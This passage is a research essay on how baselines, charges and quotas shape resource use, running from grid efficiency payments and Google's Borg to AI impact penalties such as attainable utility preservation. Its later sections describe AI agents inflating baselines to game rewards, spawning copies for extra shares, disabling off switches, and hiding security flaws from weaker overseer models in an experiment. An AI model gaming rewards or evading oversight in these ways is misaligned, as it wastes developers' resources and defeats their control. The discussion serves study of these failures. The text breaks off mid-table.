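A recent dispute concerns payments for energy efficiency. PJM and MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, used to pay companies for lasting reductions in demand, such as those from more efficient refrigerators. American Efficient, a company in Durham, North Carolina, bought sales data from large retailers, calculated how much electricity the efficient products should save, and sold those savings to the grid operators.

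In April 2026 FERC ordered the company to pay a $722 million penalty and give back about $410 million. FERC found that it had not caused the savings. According to INDY Week, the company paid retailers as little as 12 cents per refrigerator, and investigators saw no evidence that this led stores to promote efficient models. The company denies wrongdoing and says FERC misread its agreements with the grid operators.

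*What Regulators Can't See* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Foley Hoag, explains why the payments continued for more than a decade. Grid operators can meter a power station, but they can only estimate the saving from a light bulb by comparing it with the bulb someone would otherwise have bought. PJM relied largely on American Efficient's own sworn statements and had not reviewed the company's contracts with the retailers. At its peak, the company provided over 70% of the energy-efficiency resources in PJM's market.

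The company filed for bankruptcy in July 2026, reporting assets of at most $10 million. FERC's list of penalties still showed the case as pending at the start of December, and a court could reduce or cancel the penalty. PJM and MISO have decided to stop paying for energy efficiency in these markets, which removes both the false savings and any real ones the payments produced.

### Fixed benchmarks, control groups and plain prices

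A fixed benchmark is a baseline that the participant cannot influence, such as the 1% ratio for HFC-23. It removes the reason to inflate but treats participants unequally. The table shows two households on an event day. One normally uses 80 units and the other 120, and each could cut its use by 10. Positive numbers are payments to the household.

| Rule | Normal use 80: no cut | Normal use 80: cut of 10 | Normal use 120: no cut | Normal use 120: cut of 10 |
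|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebate of 5 below own past average | 0 | +50 | 0 | +50 |
| Rebate of 5 below a benchmark of 100 | +100 | +150 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra charge of 5 per unit | −400 | −350 | −600 | −550 |
| Extra charge of 5 per unit, with a fixed credit of 500 | +100 | +150 | −100 | −50 |

Only the first rule rewards inflation, though it looks the fairest. Under the benchmark, the smaller household gets 100 without cutting its use, while the larger one gains nothing from a cut of 10 because it would still be above 100. If the scheme is voluntary, only the smaller household will join.

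A randomly chosen control group provides a benchmark that moves with conditions. If a heat wave raises the group's average to 130, the benchmark rises with it, and no participant can raise it by wasting power. This is the best way to measure a scheme's total savings, as in Anaheim and in Yale's first trial of its carbon charge. It works less well for paying individuals, since a household in a small flat will always use less than the control group's average. It also requires leaving some people out of the scheme.

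A plain price needs no baseline. Each household in the table saves 50 by cutting 10 units, whatever it used last week, and it gains nothing by using more on an ordinary day. Utilities often avoid such pricing because customers dislike paying more on hot days. The fixed credit in the last row lowers the bill without changing the reward for saving, as long as the utility does not base the credit on the household's recent use.

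Prices may also work better than rebates in practice. In a trial in Washington, D.C., from 2008 to 2009, households charged a high price at critical times cut their summer peak use by 34%, while those offered a rebate cut theirs by 13%. This difference could have arisen without inflated baselines, because people may react more strongly to a loss than to a missed gain, and the households that accepted the high price may have been the ones most willing to cut back.

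### Rewarding an agent for using less than before

A developer might reward an AI agent for using less computing power than it averaged on its last ten tasks. The agent in the first section's worked example uses 25 units per task when nothing restrains it. Suppose it does ten ordinary tasks and then one on which it earns a reward for savings, and it is trained on its total score for all 11.

| Rule | Units per ordinary task | Units on the rewarded task | Total for 11 tasks |
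|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25 | 25 | 275 |
| Reward of 1 per unit below its own average | 30.9 | 6.25 | 315 |
| Reward of 5 per unit below its own average | 100 | 0.7 | 1,001 |
| Reward of 5 per unit below a fixed baseline of 25 | 25 | 0.7 | 251 |
| Charge of 1 per unit on every task | 6.25 | 6.25 | 69 |

The larger reward produces a saving of more than 99 units on the rewarded task but almost quadruples total use. A developer who watched only the rewarded tasks would think the scheme was a great success. With the charge, an extra unit on any task lowers the agent's score, so the agent gains nothing by inflating its use.

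If every task earned the reward, and the agent also lost points for exceeding its average, the scheme would have no effect. An agent that used one more unit would lose 5 points now, but its baseline would rise by a tenth of a unit for each of the next ten tasks, and it would earn the 5 points back. Soviet bonuses had the same weakness when planners raised targets after a good year.

This inflation can arise in training only if the agent's resource use on one task affects its score on another. When developers score each task separately and set the baseline from earlier rollouts, a wasteful rollout gets none of the later benefit, so training does not favor it. The risk returns when one rollout contains many tasks, or when an agent that plans ahead can read how the developers calculate its allowance.

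For an agent in training, a fixed baseline is also unnecessary. With a rate r, a baseline B and use of q units, the reward is:

r × (B − q) = rB − rq

The term rB is the same for every rollout of a task, so it cancels in training and leaves a charge of r per unit. Grid operators need rB because a paper mill will not volunteer for a scheme that only charges it, but developers can leave it out because they do not have to persuade an agent to join.

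Some penalties on an AI agent's side effects also use baselines, and a developer can estimate a baseline by rerunning a policy, which was not possible with a mill in Maine. If a developer must take a baseline from an agent's own record, a minimum is harder to inflate than an average or a maximum. Every wasteful task raises an average, and a single one is enough to raise a maximum, but a minimum rises only if the agent is wasteful every time. *LightSearcher* uses a minimum, much as the rules for HFC-23 used each plant's lowest ratio.

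Rewarding an agent for resources it turns down would recreate the problem with American Efficient. An agent could look up ten machines for rent that it didn't need, decline them all and be rewarded for it. The developer would have to judge whether the agent would otherwise have rented them, which isn't necessary if the developer charges the agent for the machines it does rent.

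## Computing quotas at Google and token budgets in firms

Firms also ration computing power among their own teams. A firm that owns the computers needs no baseline, because it can charge each team for the computing power that team uses. Chargeback means billing a team for its use of shared resources, and showback means reporting the cost without billing the team. A firm can combine either one with a quota.

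With chargeback, the firm must also decide whether to bill teams for what they use or what they reserve. If a team reserves 100 units of memory and uses 40, a bill for use covers only the 40, so the team pays nothing for the idle 60 even though no other team can reserve them. A bill for reservations covers all 100. Google bills its teams for what they reserve, and they still reserve far more than they use.

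### Quota by priority

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, the system that assigns hundreds of thousands of jobs to Google's machines. Every job has a priority. Services such as Gmail run at production priority, and work that can wait runs at a lower priority. When a cluster is full, Borg stops low-priority jobs to make room for higher-priority ones.

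A team also needs quota, which it buys for a particular cluster, priority and period. Its quota might cover 20 terabytes of memory at production priority until the end of July. Borg immediately rejects any job that would exceed the team's quota.

Quota costs more at higher priorities. Google sells no more production quota than its machines can supply, so a team that holds it can expect its jobs to run. Because of this guarantee, many teams buy more than they need in case their service gains users when capacity is short, much as Soviet factories hoarded steel.

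Google responded by overselling quota at low priorities. Every user has unlimited quota at priority zero, with no promise that a job will start. If teams have bought all 100 units of a cluster's production quota but are running only 60 units of work, low-priority jobs can use the other 40 until the owners want them. Teams still overbuy, but fewer machines sit idle as a result. This works because Borg can take back a processor at short notice. Soviet planners could not have done the same with steel, because a factory cannot return steel it has already used.

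### Why users misstate what a job needs

Engineers must also tell Borg how much each job needs. Borg normally kills a task that exceeds its stated memory, so users ask for more than they expect to use. About five minutes after a task starts, Borg starts lowering its estimate of the task's needs toward actual use plus a safety margin, and lends the difference to jobs that can tolerate interruption. About a fifth of the work in a typical cluster runs on resources reclaimed this way.

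Some users instead padded their requests to keep other jobs off the same machine, because early versions of Borg did little to stop jobs from slowing each other down. Borg could reclaim only part of this padding because of the safety margin. Google later isolated jobs from one another much better, which addressed the users' complaint.

Users understate their needs when they benefit from doing so. Borg slows down a task that exceeds its requested processor time but does not kill it, and often lets it use idle processors. A small request is also easier to fit onto a busy machine. A fifth of lower-priority tasks have requests of less than a tenth of a processor core, and Verma and colleagues explain that users request little for batch jobs so that the jobs start easily and then run on spare capacity. An AI agent that must declare its needs in advance would have similar incentives. Training would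 favor high requests if exceeding them ended the rollout, and low requests if exceeding them carried little penalty.

### An auction for computing capacity

Google also tried letting teams bid for quota. Stokely, Winget and colleagues describe the experiment in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, a 2009 paper they posted online only in 2025. Teams received budget dollars and could trade processors, memory and disk space with one another and with the company. Each bid listed combinations of resources that would suit the team equally well, for instance in different clusters, and the most the team would pay for one of them.

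The prices came from a clock auction, which a program ran in rounds:

1. It set a starting price for each resource in each cluster.
2. It found the cheapest combination each bidder would accept, and dropped bidders for whom even that cost too much.
3. Wherever bidders wanted more than was available, it raised the price slightly and repeated the second step.
4. It stopped when demand no longer exceeded supply anywhere.

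Every winner then paid the same price per unit of a given resource.

Suppose cluster A has 10 units to sell and cluster B has 25. Each of three teams wants 8 units in A. The first team cannot move to B, the second could use 10 units in B instead, and the third could use 12 in B. All three can afford any of these options, and the price in B stays at 1.

| Price in A | First team | Second team | Third team | Units wanted in A |
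|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A | A | A | 24 |
| 1.3 | A | B | A | 16 |
| 1.6 | A | B | B | 8 |

The auction ends at 1.6. The teams with the lowest moving costs have moved, and Google did not have to find out each team's costs.

Google based the starting prices on how busy each cluster was:

starting price = cost of the resource × weight for current utilization

The weight was above 1 in overused clusters and at most 1 in underused ones. It rose much faster between 80% and 99% utilization than between 15% and 40%, because Google gained little from moving work between two underused clusters. This resembles a Pigouvian price, since a job in a nearly full cluster takes room that other teams need.

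Google ran six auctions over several months. Most bids to buy were for space in underused clusters, and most offers to sell were for space in overused ones. Several large teams sold their space in expensive clusters and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay. Bidders also learned what things cost, and the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.92% to 0.25% and then to 0.09% over the last three auctions.

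This is good evidence that engineers respond to differences in price, but weaker evidence for auctions. The starting prices already pushed teams toward underused clusters, and the auctions weren't compared with fixed prices that followed utilization. As prices in different auctions diverged, teams also became better at profiting by buying in one and selling in another, and Google redesigned its internal budgeting partly to discourage hoarding and overestimating.

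### Automatic sizing

*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that charges and quotas help discourage teams at Google from padding their resource requests, but "in practice have only limited effect", because running short usually hurts a team much more than asking for less helps it. The Autopilot program sets the limits instead. It keeps adjusting each job's limit based on past use, with either a simple rule or a method that learns which rule would have worked best for that job. The learning method balances the harm of exceeding a limit against the waste of leaving resources idle, and adds a penalty for changing the limit too often.

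The table covers a sample of 20,000 jobs. It compares each job's memory limit with its use near the day's peak, so memory needed for ordinary busy periods does not count as unused.

| How the limit was set | Average share of the limit unused |
|---|---|
| By hand, strictly enforced | 60% |
| By hand, enforced only when the machine was short of memory | 46% |
| Autopilot, simple rule | 31% |
| Autopilot, learning method | 23% |

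Jobs that suit Autopilot may differ from the rest, so Rzadca and colleagues also followed 500 jobs that switched to it in the same month. The average unused share of memory fell from 75% in the month before the switch to 20% in the month after, and total unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. The number of job-days with at least one out-of-memory failure also fell, from 348 to 48. The sample includes only jobs that switched successfully and has no control group, but a change this large is hard to explain without Autopilot.

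The lower failure count shows that engineers had often given the extra memory to the wrong jobs. They also rarely revised their limits, making only 334 changes in a month across 10,000 jobs with limits set by hand. Rzadca and colleagues estimate that each change takes half an hour, and engineers may not find a lower bill worth that time.

Capacity can go unused even when users don't pad their requests. Kambatla, Yarlagadda and colleagues show in *UBIS* that a cluster of 2,200 machines at Yahoo used less than half its memory and processor time even when users had reserved all of it. In their sample jobs, average memory use was about half the highest peak. A user who requested only enough for that peak would therefore leave about half the memory idle on average.

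Google's figures probably understate how strongly an AI agent in training would respond to a charge, because engineers are reluctant to revise a setting, while every scored rollout can adjust the agent's policy. Like the engineers, though, the agent loses more by failing than by asking for too much. Software that sizes each allowance from measured use can reduce the excess without a higher charge. But if a larger allowance is valuable and use is free, the agent can get one by wasting what it has.

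### Busy loops, borrowed slots and padded run times

Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy for a required share of the time, such as 80%. Some users ran busy loops, programs that repeat a pointless calculation, to reach that share.

Their other example comes from a cloud provider that used MapReduce, which splits large computations into a "map" step that processes pieces of the data separately and a "reduce" step that combines the results. The provider had separate quotas for each step, and users who found the map quota too low wrote their map work so that it ran in reduce slots. These are brief anecdotes about unnamed companies, so they show what users can do but not how common it is. If a developer charged an agent for web searches but not for running code, the agent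 could similarly avoid the charge by running a program that searches the web.

At supercomputing centers, users estimate how long each job will run, and the scheduler uses these estimates for backfilling, which means starting a short job early in a gap before a larger job is due to begin. A shorter estimate makes an early start more likely, but the scheduler kills jobs that overrun. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson found in *Modeling User Runtime Estimates* that 24% of jobs at one center requested the 18-hour maximum. At Cerfacs, a French research center, 40% of one year's production jobs finished in less than half the time requested.

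Padding a job's time request makes scheduling worse, because a one-hour job labeled as 18 hours will not fit into a two-hour gap. If every user asked for the maximum, backfilling would stop completely. But this padding does not leave processors idle the way excess memory requests do. King's College London's *HPC and Sustainability* (2026) explains that a cluster can release the remaining time as soon as a job ends.

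Tsafrir and colleagues think users give long estimates out of ignorance and caution. This fits their finding that about 90% of jobs used only some 20 different values, such as ten minutes or one hour. Users seem to pick a familiar round number rather than calculate how much padding would be best. Their paper *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* proposes that the scheduler plan with its own predictions but still use the user's estimate to decide when to kill a job. A developer could likewise use a forecast to plan capacity for an AI agent and a more generous limit to stop runaway tasks.

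### What a strategy-proof rule guarantees

A rule for dividing resources is strategy-proof if no user can do better by misstating what they need, whatever other users report. Ghodsi and colleagues designed dominant resource fairness to have this property. A user's dominant resource is the one for which their tasks need the largest share of the total supply. The rule gives every user the same share of their own dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

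In the paper's example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so her dominant resource is memory. Each of Bob's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so his dominant resource is processors. Ann gets 12 gigabytes and Bob gets 6 processors, each two thirds of the cluster's total. Each also gets enough of the other resource to run their tasks. The table compares this allocation with a market in which Ann and Bob each start with half of every resource and trade at prices that balance supply and demand.

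| Rule | Bob's claim per task | Ann's tasks | Bob's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant resource fairness | 1 gigabyte (true) | 3 | 2 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 2 gigabytes (false) | 3 | 2 |
| Market | 1 gigabyte (true) | 4.09 | 1.64 |
| Market | 2 gigabytes (false) | 3.60 | 1.80 |

Bob gains 10% in the market by exaggerating his need for memory, but nothing under dominant resource fairness. If he instead claimed to need 6 processors per task, under that rule he would get 6 processors but only 1 gigabyte, enough to run one of his real tasks.

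The proof assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions and can use any fraction of a task. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) show in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that if a fraction of a task has no value, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee both that it wastes nothing and that every user does at least as well as with an equal split.

Parkes and colleagues show that, even with divisible tasks, a strategy-proof rule (one under which users gain nothing by lying about their needs) may achieve only about 1/m of the greatest possible total value, where m is the number of kinds of resource. Sadok, Campista and Costa point out that dominant resource fairness ignores past use and is fair only while users' demands stay the same.

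The rule also takes the list of users as given. If Bob could register under a second name, he could collect two shares. An AI agent that can start copies of itself could do the same, so a developer would have to give the agent and its copies a single share between them.

Strategy-proofness prevents users from gaining by lying about their needs, but it doesn't stop them from wanting more. In the model, users always benefit from running another task and aren't charged for their share. An agent could therefore report its needs truthfully and still take everything the rule allowed. A developer who wants it to take less would also need to charge it for what it takes.

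### Taking back unused time

Research centers that give away computing time often reclaim what projects don't use. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing center in Berkeley, explains on its *Allocation Reductions* page that some projects were short of time while others were not going to use all of theirs. On October 1, 2024, 23.9% of projects had already used at least 90% of their original time on graphics processors, while only 39.7% were on pace to do so by the end of the year.

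The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US energy laboratory, compares each project's use for the year so far with the project's own plan for that period. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* gives the following scale.

| Share of planned time used so far | Share of planned time removed |
|---|---|
| More than 70% | None |
| 55% to 70% | 20% |
| 40% to 55% | 35% |
| 20% to 40% | 55% |
| Less than 20% | 80% |

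The steps in this scale create an incentive to waste computing time. Suppose a project has 100,000 units for the year and planned to use 25,000 of them in the first quarter. If it has used 69% of those 25,000, it loses 5,000 units and has 77,750 left. If it runs 500 units of pointless jobs just before the review, it reaches 71%, loses nothing and has 82,250 left, which is 4,500 more than if it had not run them. The busy loops at Google were a response to the same kind of incentive.

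A smoother rule avoids this. Under its *Pullback Policy*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility near Chicago requires projects in one of its programs to use half their allocated computing time within seven months and takes back any shortfall. A project that has used 40,000 of 100,000 units by then loses 10,000 and has 50,000 left. If it had wasted another 10,000 units on filler jobs before the deadline, it would also have 50,000 left, so it gains nothing by running them.

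NERSC measures each project's use against the quarterly forecasts in its proposal. This allows for projects that have good reasons to start slowly, but a project could also protect its time by forecasting that it will do most of its work late in the year. NERSC says it will step in if the combined forecasts put too much use in one quarter.

Cutting an AI agent's allowance when its use falls below a sharp threshold would likewise reward unneeded calls if its training reward included the effect on later tasks.

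### A price or a limit?

Martin Weitzman, the economist who analyzed the Soviet bonuses, asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when a regulator should set a price and when it should set a quantity. When costs are uncertain, a price works better if the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, and a quantity works better if it is flatter.

When an AI agent uses fewer resources, it loses some task value but avoids some harm. Suppose the next unit is worth 24 − q to the agent on a hard task and 16 − q on an easy one, where q is the number of units it already uses. The two kinds of task are equally common, and the developers cannot tell them apart in advance. The next unit harms others by 10 + m(q − 10), where m is the increase in harm per unit with each additional unit used.

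With a charge of 10, the agent uses 14 units on hard tasks and 6 on easy ones, while with a limit of 10 it uses 10 on both. The table shows the average value lost under each rule, compared with ideal use.

| Rise in harm per unit (m) | Ideal use, easy and hard tasks | Loss with a charge of 10 | Loss with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3 and 12.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 8 and 12 | 4 | 4 |
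| 2 | 8.7 and 11.3 | 10.7 | 2.7 |

When harm per unit rises slowly, ideal use varies a lot with the task, and the charge lets it vary. When harm rises quickly, ideal use hardly changes, and the limit keeps it steady. In general, the average advantage of the charge is:

σ²(s − m)/(2s²)

Here σ² is the variance of the uncertain value, which is 16 in the example, and s is how quickly the agent's value per unit falls, which is 1. Uncertainty about the level of harm does not appear in the formula because it makes both rules perform worse by the same amount, as long as it is unrelated to the agent's needs.

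In the extreme case, harm jumps once use passes a threshold, such as when a shared server runs out of memory and every job on it fails. Suppose each unit used does a harm of 10, and using more than 12 units causes a failure that adds 100 to the harm.

| Rule | Use on easy tasks | Use on hard tasks | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 10 | 6 | 14 (server fails) | 8 |
| Limit of 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
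| Charge of 12 | 4 | 12 | 56 |
| Charge of 10 and limit of 12 | 6 | 12 | 57 |

The charge of 10 is exactly right below the threshold but leads to large losses above it. Raising it to 12 does almost as well as the combined rule, but only because hard tasks never need more than the developers expected. If the first unit on some task were worth 26 instead of 24, the agent would pay 12 per unit, use 14 units and bring down the server. A limit would prevent this, however much the agent valued the extra units.

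Borg similarly limits processor time less strictly than memory. Running short of processor time slows jobs down gradually, so Borg usually lets tasks exceed their processor limits when there is spare capacity. When memory runs out, Borg has to kill a task, so most tasks have to stay within their memory limits. For an AI agent, ordinary computing time is usually closer to the processor case, while the password to a payment system is closer to the memory case because a single use can do most of the damage.

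### Token leaderboards and spending caps

In early 2026 some technology firms wanted their employees to use more AI, and measured that use in tokens, the units AI companies bill by. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by the tokens they used. The Information reported in April that the leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees, who had used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some employees left agents running for hours to climb the ranking. The leaderboard came down within days of the report.

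Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on a leaderboard. In May the Financial Times reported that some employees were giving AI agents unnecessary tasks to raise their numbers. Amazon had told staff it would not use the figures to judge their performance, but some believed managers were watching.

A leaderboard is a form of showback because it reports use without billing for it. Showback normally embarrasses the heaviest users, but these leaderboards honored them. Extra use could only improve an employee's position, so employees responded much as the agents in *Synthesize and Reward* would have without a penalty for excess tool calls.

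Uber's chief technology officer said in April that the company had already spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools. Uber later limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, according to Bloomberg. Microsoft instead began canceling licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in one large division and moving engineers there to its own Copilot tool.

Press accounts of these measures report the limits but not what employees produced before and after them. A binding cap reduces recorded spending almost by definition, so a lower bill would not show whether the firm had lost useful work or only waste. Spending could also rise elsewhere, because an engineer who reaches Uber's limit on one tool can switch to another, and one with no approved tool left may turn to a personal account.

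Weitzman's comparison suggests that an equal cap is a poor fit for this problem. A dollar spent on tokens costs the firm a dollar whoever spends it, so the harm per unit is flat, while the value varies greatly between engineers. Suppose one engineer produces $2 of value per dollar of tokens, up to $3,000 a month, and another produces 50 cents. Under a cap of $1,500 each, they together spend $3,000 and produce $3,750. If each had to justify every dollar against its full cost, the first would spend $3,000 and the second nothing, producing $6,000 for the same bill.

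That result requires engineers to have a reason to care about the cost, for instance because their team can spend leftover token money on other things. Billing a distant department would change little. Even with good chargeback, a firm would want a high cap to protect against an agent that runs all weekend by mistake, since nobody is there to respond to the price.

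## Penalties on gaining power in AI research

Google can bill its teams for processors because it knows what to count. An AI agent might gain something that nobody thought to price, such as a password or control of a machine. Some AI researchers therefore penalize an agent for changes in what it could do, whatever causes them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents such a penalty as a way to counter the tendency that the power-seeking theorems describe.

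### How attainable utility preservation works

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced the best-known penalty of this kind, usually shortened to AUP. The developers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need not relate to the task. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best total score it could get on that goal after taking action a in situation s. Later points count slightly less than earlier ones. The penalty adds up how far the action changes these scores, compared with doing nothing (∅):

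penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s)

The scale is the sum of the scores after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a crate blocks an agent's shortest route. The agent can step around the crate or push it into a corner, where it will be stuck for good. Each of three auxiliary goals is worth 1 point, minus about 1% for every step the agent takes to reach it.

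| Next action | Agent at the window | Crate by the door | Crate on the ramp | Total change | Change ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.951 | 0.923 | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |
| Step around the crate | 0.961 | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Push it into the corner | 0.961 | 0 | 0 | 1.837 | 0.661 |

With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.44 points for the push and 0.007 for the step. It would lose only 0.03 points on a detour of four such steps, so it goes around, although nobody told it to keep crates out of corners.

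The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent could disable its off switch without being penalized, because staying on makes it more able to achieve almost any goal.

However, the formula penalizes an agent little for taking a resource that it could take later anyway. Suppose an auxiliary goal is behind a locked door, and the key will stay on a nearby table. Taking the key now instead of one step later raises the goal's score from 0.895 to 0.904. If the key were about to disappear, taking it would raise the score from 0 to 0.904, a change 100 times as large. A charge per key would be the same in both cases. Under AUP, an agent could therefore collect many easily available resources with little penalty.

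A similar problem affects the off switch. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it at the first step changes the score for staying on by only 1, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable it at the second. The change would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down. They therefore simulate several steps of doing nothing after each choice and then compare the scores. This works for the switch but not for the key, which would still be on the table after those steps.

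### Tests in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. The full version, unlike the simpler one, simulated later steps with a perfect model of its world.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Simpler AUP | Full AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
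| Disabling its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back in danger | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. This supports the idea behind AUP that random goals can stand in for the ones people care about, because an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many others. But an agent working on the internet has no perfect model to simulate with.

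### A larger test in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. Agents trained only to score points tended to cause large side effects.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents to build gray patterns or remove red ones, and measured how much the agents disturbed green patterns that did not affect their reward. The researchers used one auxiliary goal. A program learned to compress what the agent saw during 100,000 random steps into a single number, and the goal was to make that number high.

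| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy version) | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but also lower rewards. On the third task, agents with the simpler penalty usually got no reward, because it penalized them for changes they had not caused. AUP was also useful only within a limited range of λ, and when the researchers raised λ far enough, the agents stopped moving.

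### What to compare the agent with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a related penalty that uses situations instead of goals. The reachability of a situation is 1 if the agent is already in it, lower if getting there takes more steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss compared with a baseline:

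penalty = average over all situations of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

If the number of steps needed to reach a situation doesn't matter, an action that cuts off 20 of the 100 situations the agent could otherwise reach has a penalty of 0.2. A simpler penalty checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

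All these penalties need a baseline, and each of the three usual choices can cause a different failure.

| Baseline | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Take sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| The agent never having acted | Rescue a vase from a belt, then put it back |
| Doing nothing from now on | Leave a door open, so that the wind knocks over a vase |

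With the first baseline, the agent pays for changes that other people cause, so it gains by preventing them.

The second baseline removes this problem but can reward the agent for undoing its own work. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase stays intact. If 15 steps remain after the rescue, an agent that leaves the vase alone ends with 35 points, while one that puts it back on the belt avoids most of the penalty. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents under several versions of the penalty put the vase back.

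AUP uses the third baseline, so it penalizes the rescue only once. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a weakness in this approach. When an agent leaving for a shop opens the front door, it is penalized at once for the vase that the wind will break. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. They recommend the second baseline, under which closing the door does reduce the penalty.

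Neither baseline distinguishes a desirable action, such as closing the door, from an undesirable one, such as putting the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider this problem unsolved. One proposed solution is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, but they object that this also gives the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

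Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car around a bend does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. An agent can also influence the third baseline, much as the paper mills in Maine raised theirs, because each comparison starts from the situation the agent's last action produced.

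### Large changes and harmful ones

A Pigouvian price equals the harm an action does, but these penalties measure the size of a change. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each ton of waste. If one process releases 10 tons of poison and another releases 30 tons of oxygen, the agent will choose the process that releases poison. Changing λ does not help, because the poison gets the smaller penalty at any positive λ. Developers could choose auxiliary goals that reflect what they value, but then they would have to list those values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

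Choosing λ is difficult even when size is a good guide to harm. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does useful work. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful values may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. This is most likely where small actions have large, unpredictable effects, because the penalty is then large for almost every action.

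### Power penalties in text games

Side effects remain common in language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% even among runs that completed the user's task.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of limiting agents' power in ten text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. It measured power as the sum of physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social influence. One agent received a penalty during training whenever a classifier, a program that labels text, predicted that an action would increase the agent's power or cause harm. Other agents were steered, meaning that classifiers shifted the choices of an agent already trained to score points.

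| Agent | Power (random play = 100) | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 100 | 12.0% |
| Trained for points | 164 | 29.7% |
| Trained with the penalty | 106 | 27.7% |
| Steered, with equal weight on points and the classifier | 96 | 15.6% |
| Steered by the classifier alone | 88 | 11.9% |

The training penalty removed 90% of the power above the random level and reduced points by only 7%. Mujtaba and colleagues favor steering, which does not require retraining and reduced power further. But steering with equal weighting reduced points by nearly half, so the training penalty seems the better trade-off here. The trained agents were small networks that each learned a single game. The classifier had learned from a list of specific kinds of power, so this penalty is closer to a set of unit charges than AUP is.

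### An AUP-style penalty on Claude agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's formula for language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which are weaker models that score each action the agent proposes. The penalty is the total amount by which their scores for that action differ from their scores for a cautious baseline action. Differences in either direction count, so the penalty also applies to an action that the overseers consider safer than the baseline.

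Their software picks the action with the highest value after the penalty, then adjusts λ according to the result:

new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − target rate)

Harm is 1 if the chosen action was harmful and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.3 and a target of 5%, a harmful choice raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless choices to offset one harmful choice, which keeps the long-run rate of harmful choices near 5%.

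In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made three attempts to fix each of 300 software problems, with each attempt taking a different number of turns. The researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the longest attempt about half the time. The shortest attempt was the baseline, and ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. As a check, the last column of the table uses the first and last rows to calculate the expected share of problems solved if a developer ignored the overseers and chose randomly between the shortest and longest attempts, in proportions that led to the same share of flawed fixes.

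| Rule | Flawed fixes chosen | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
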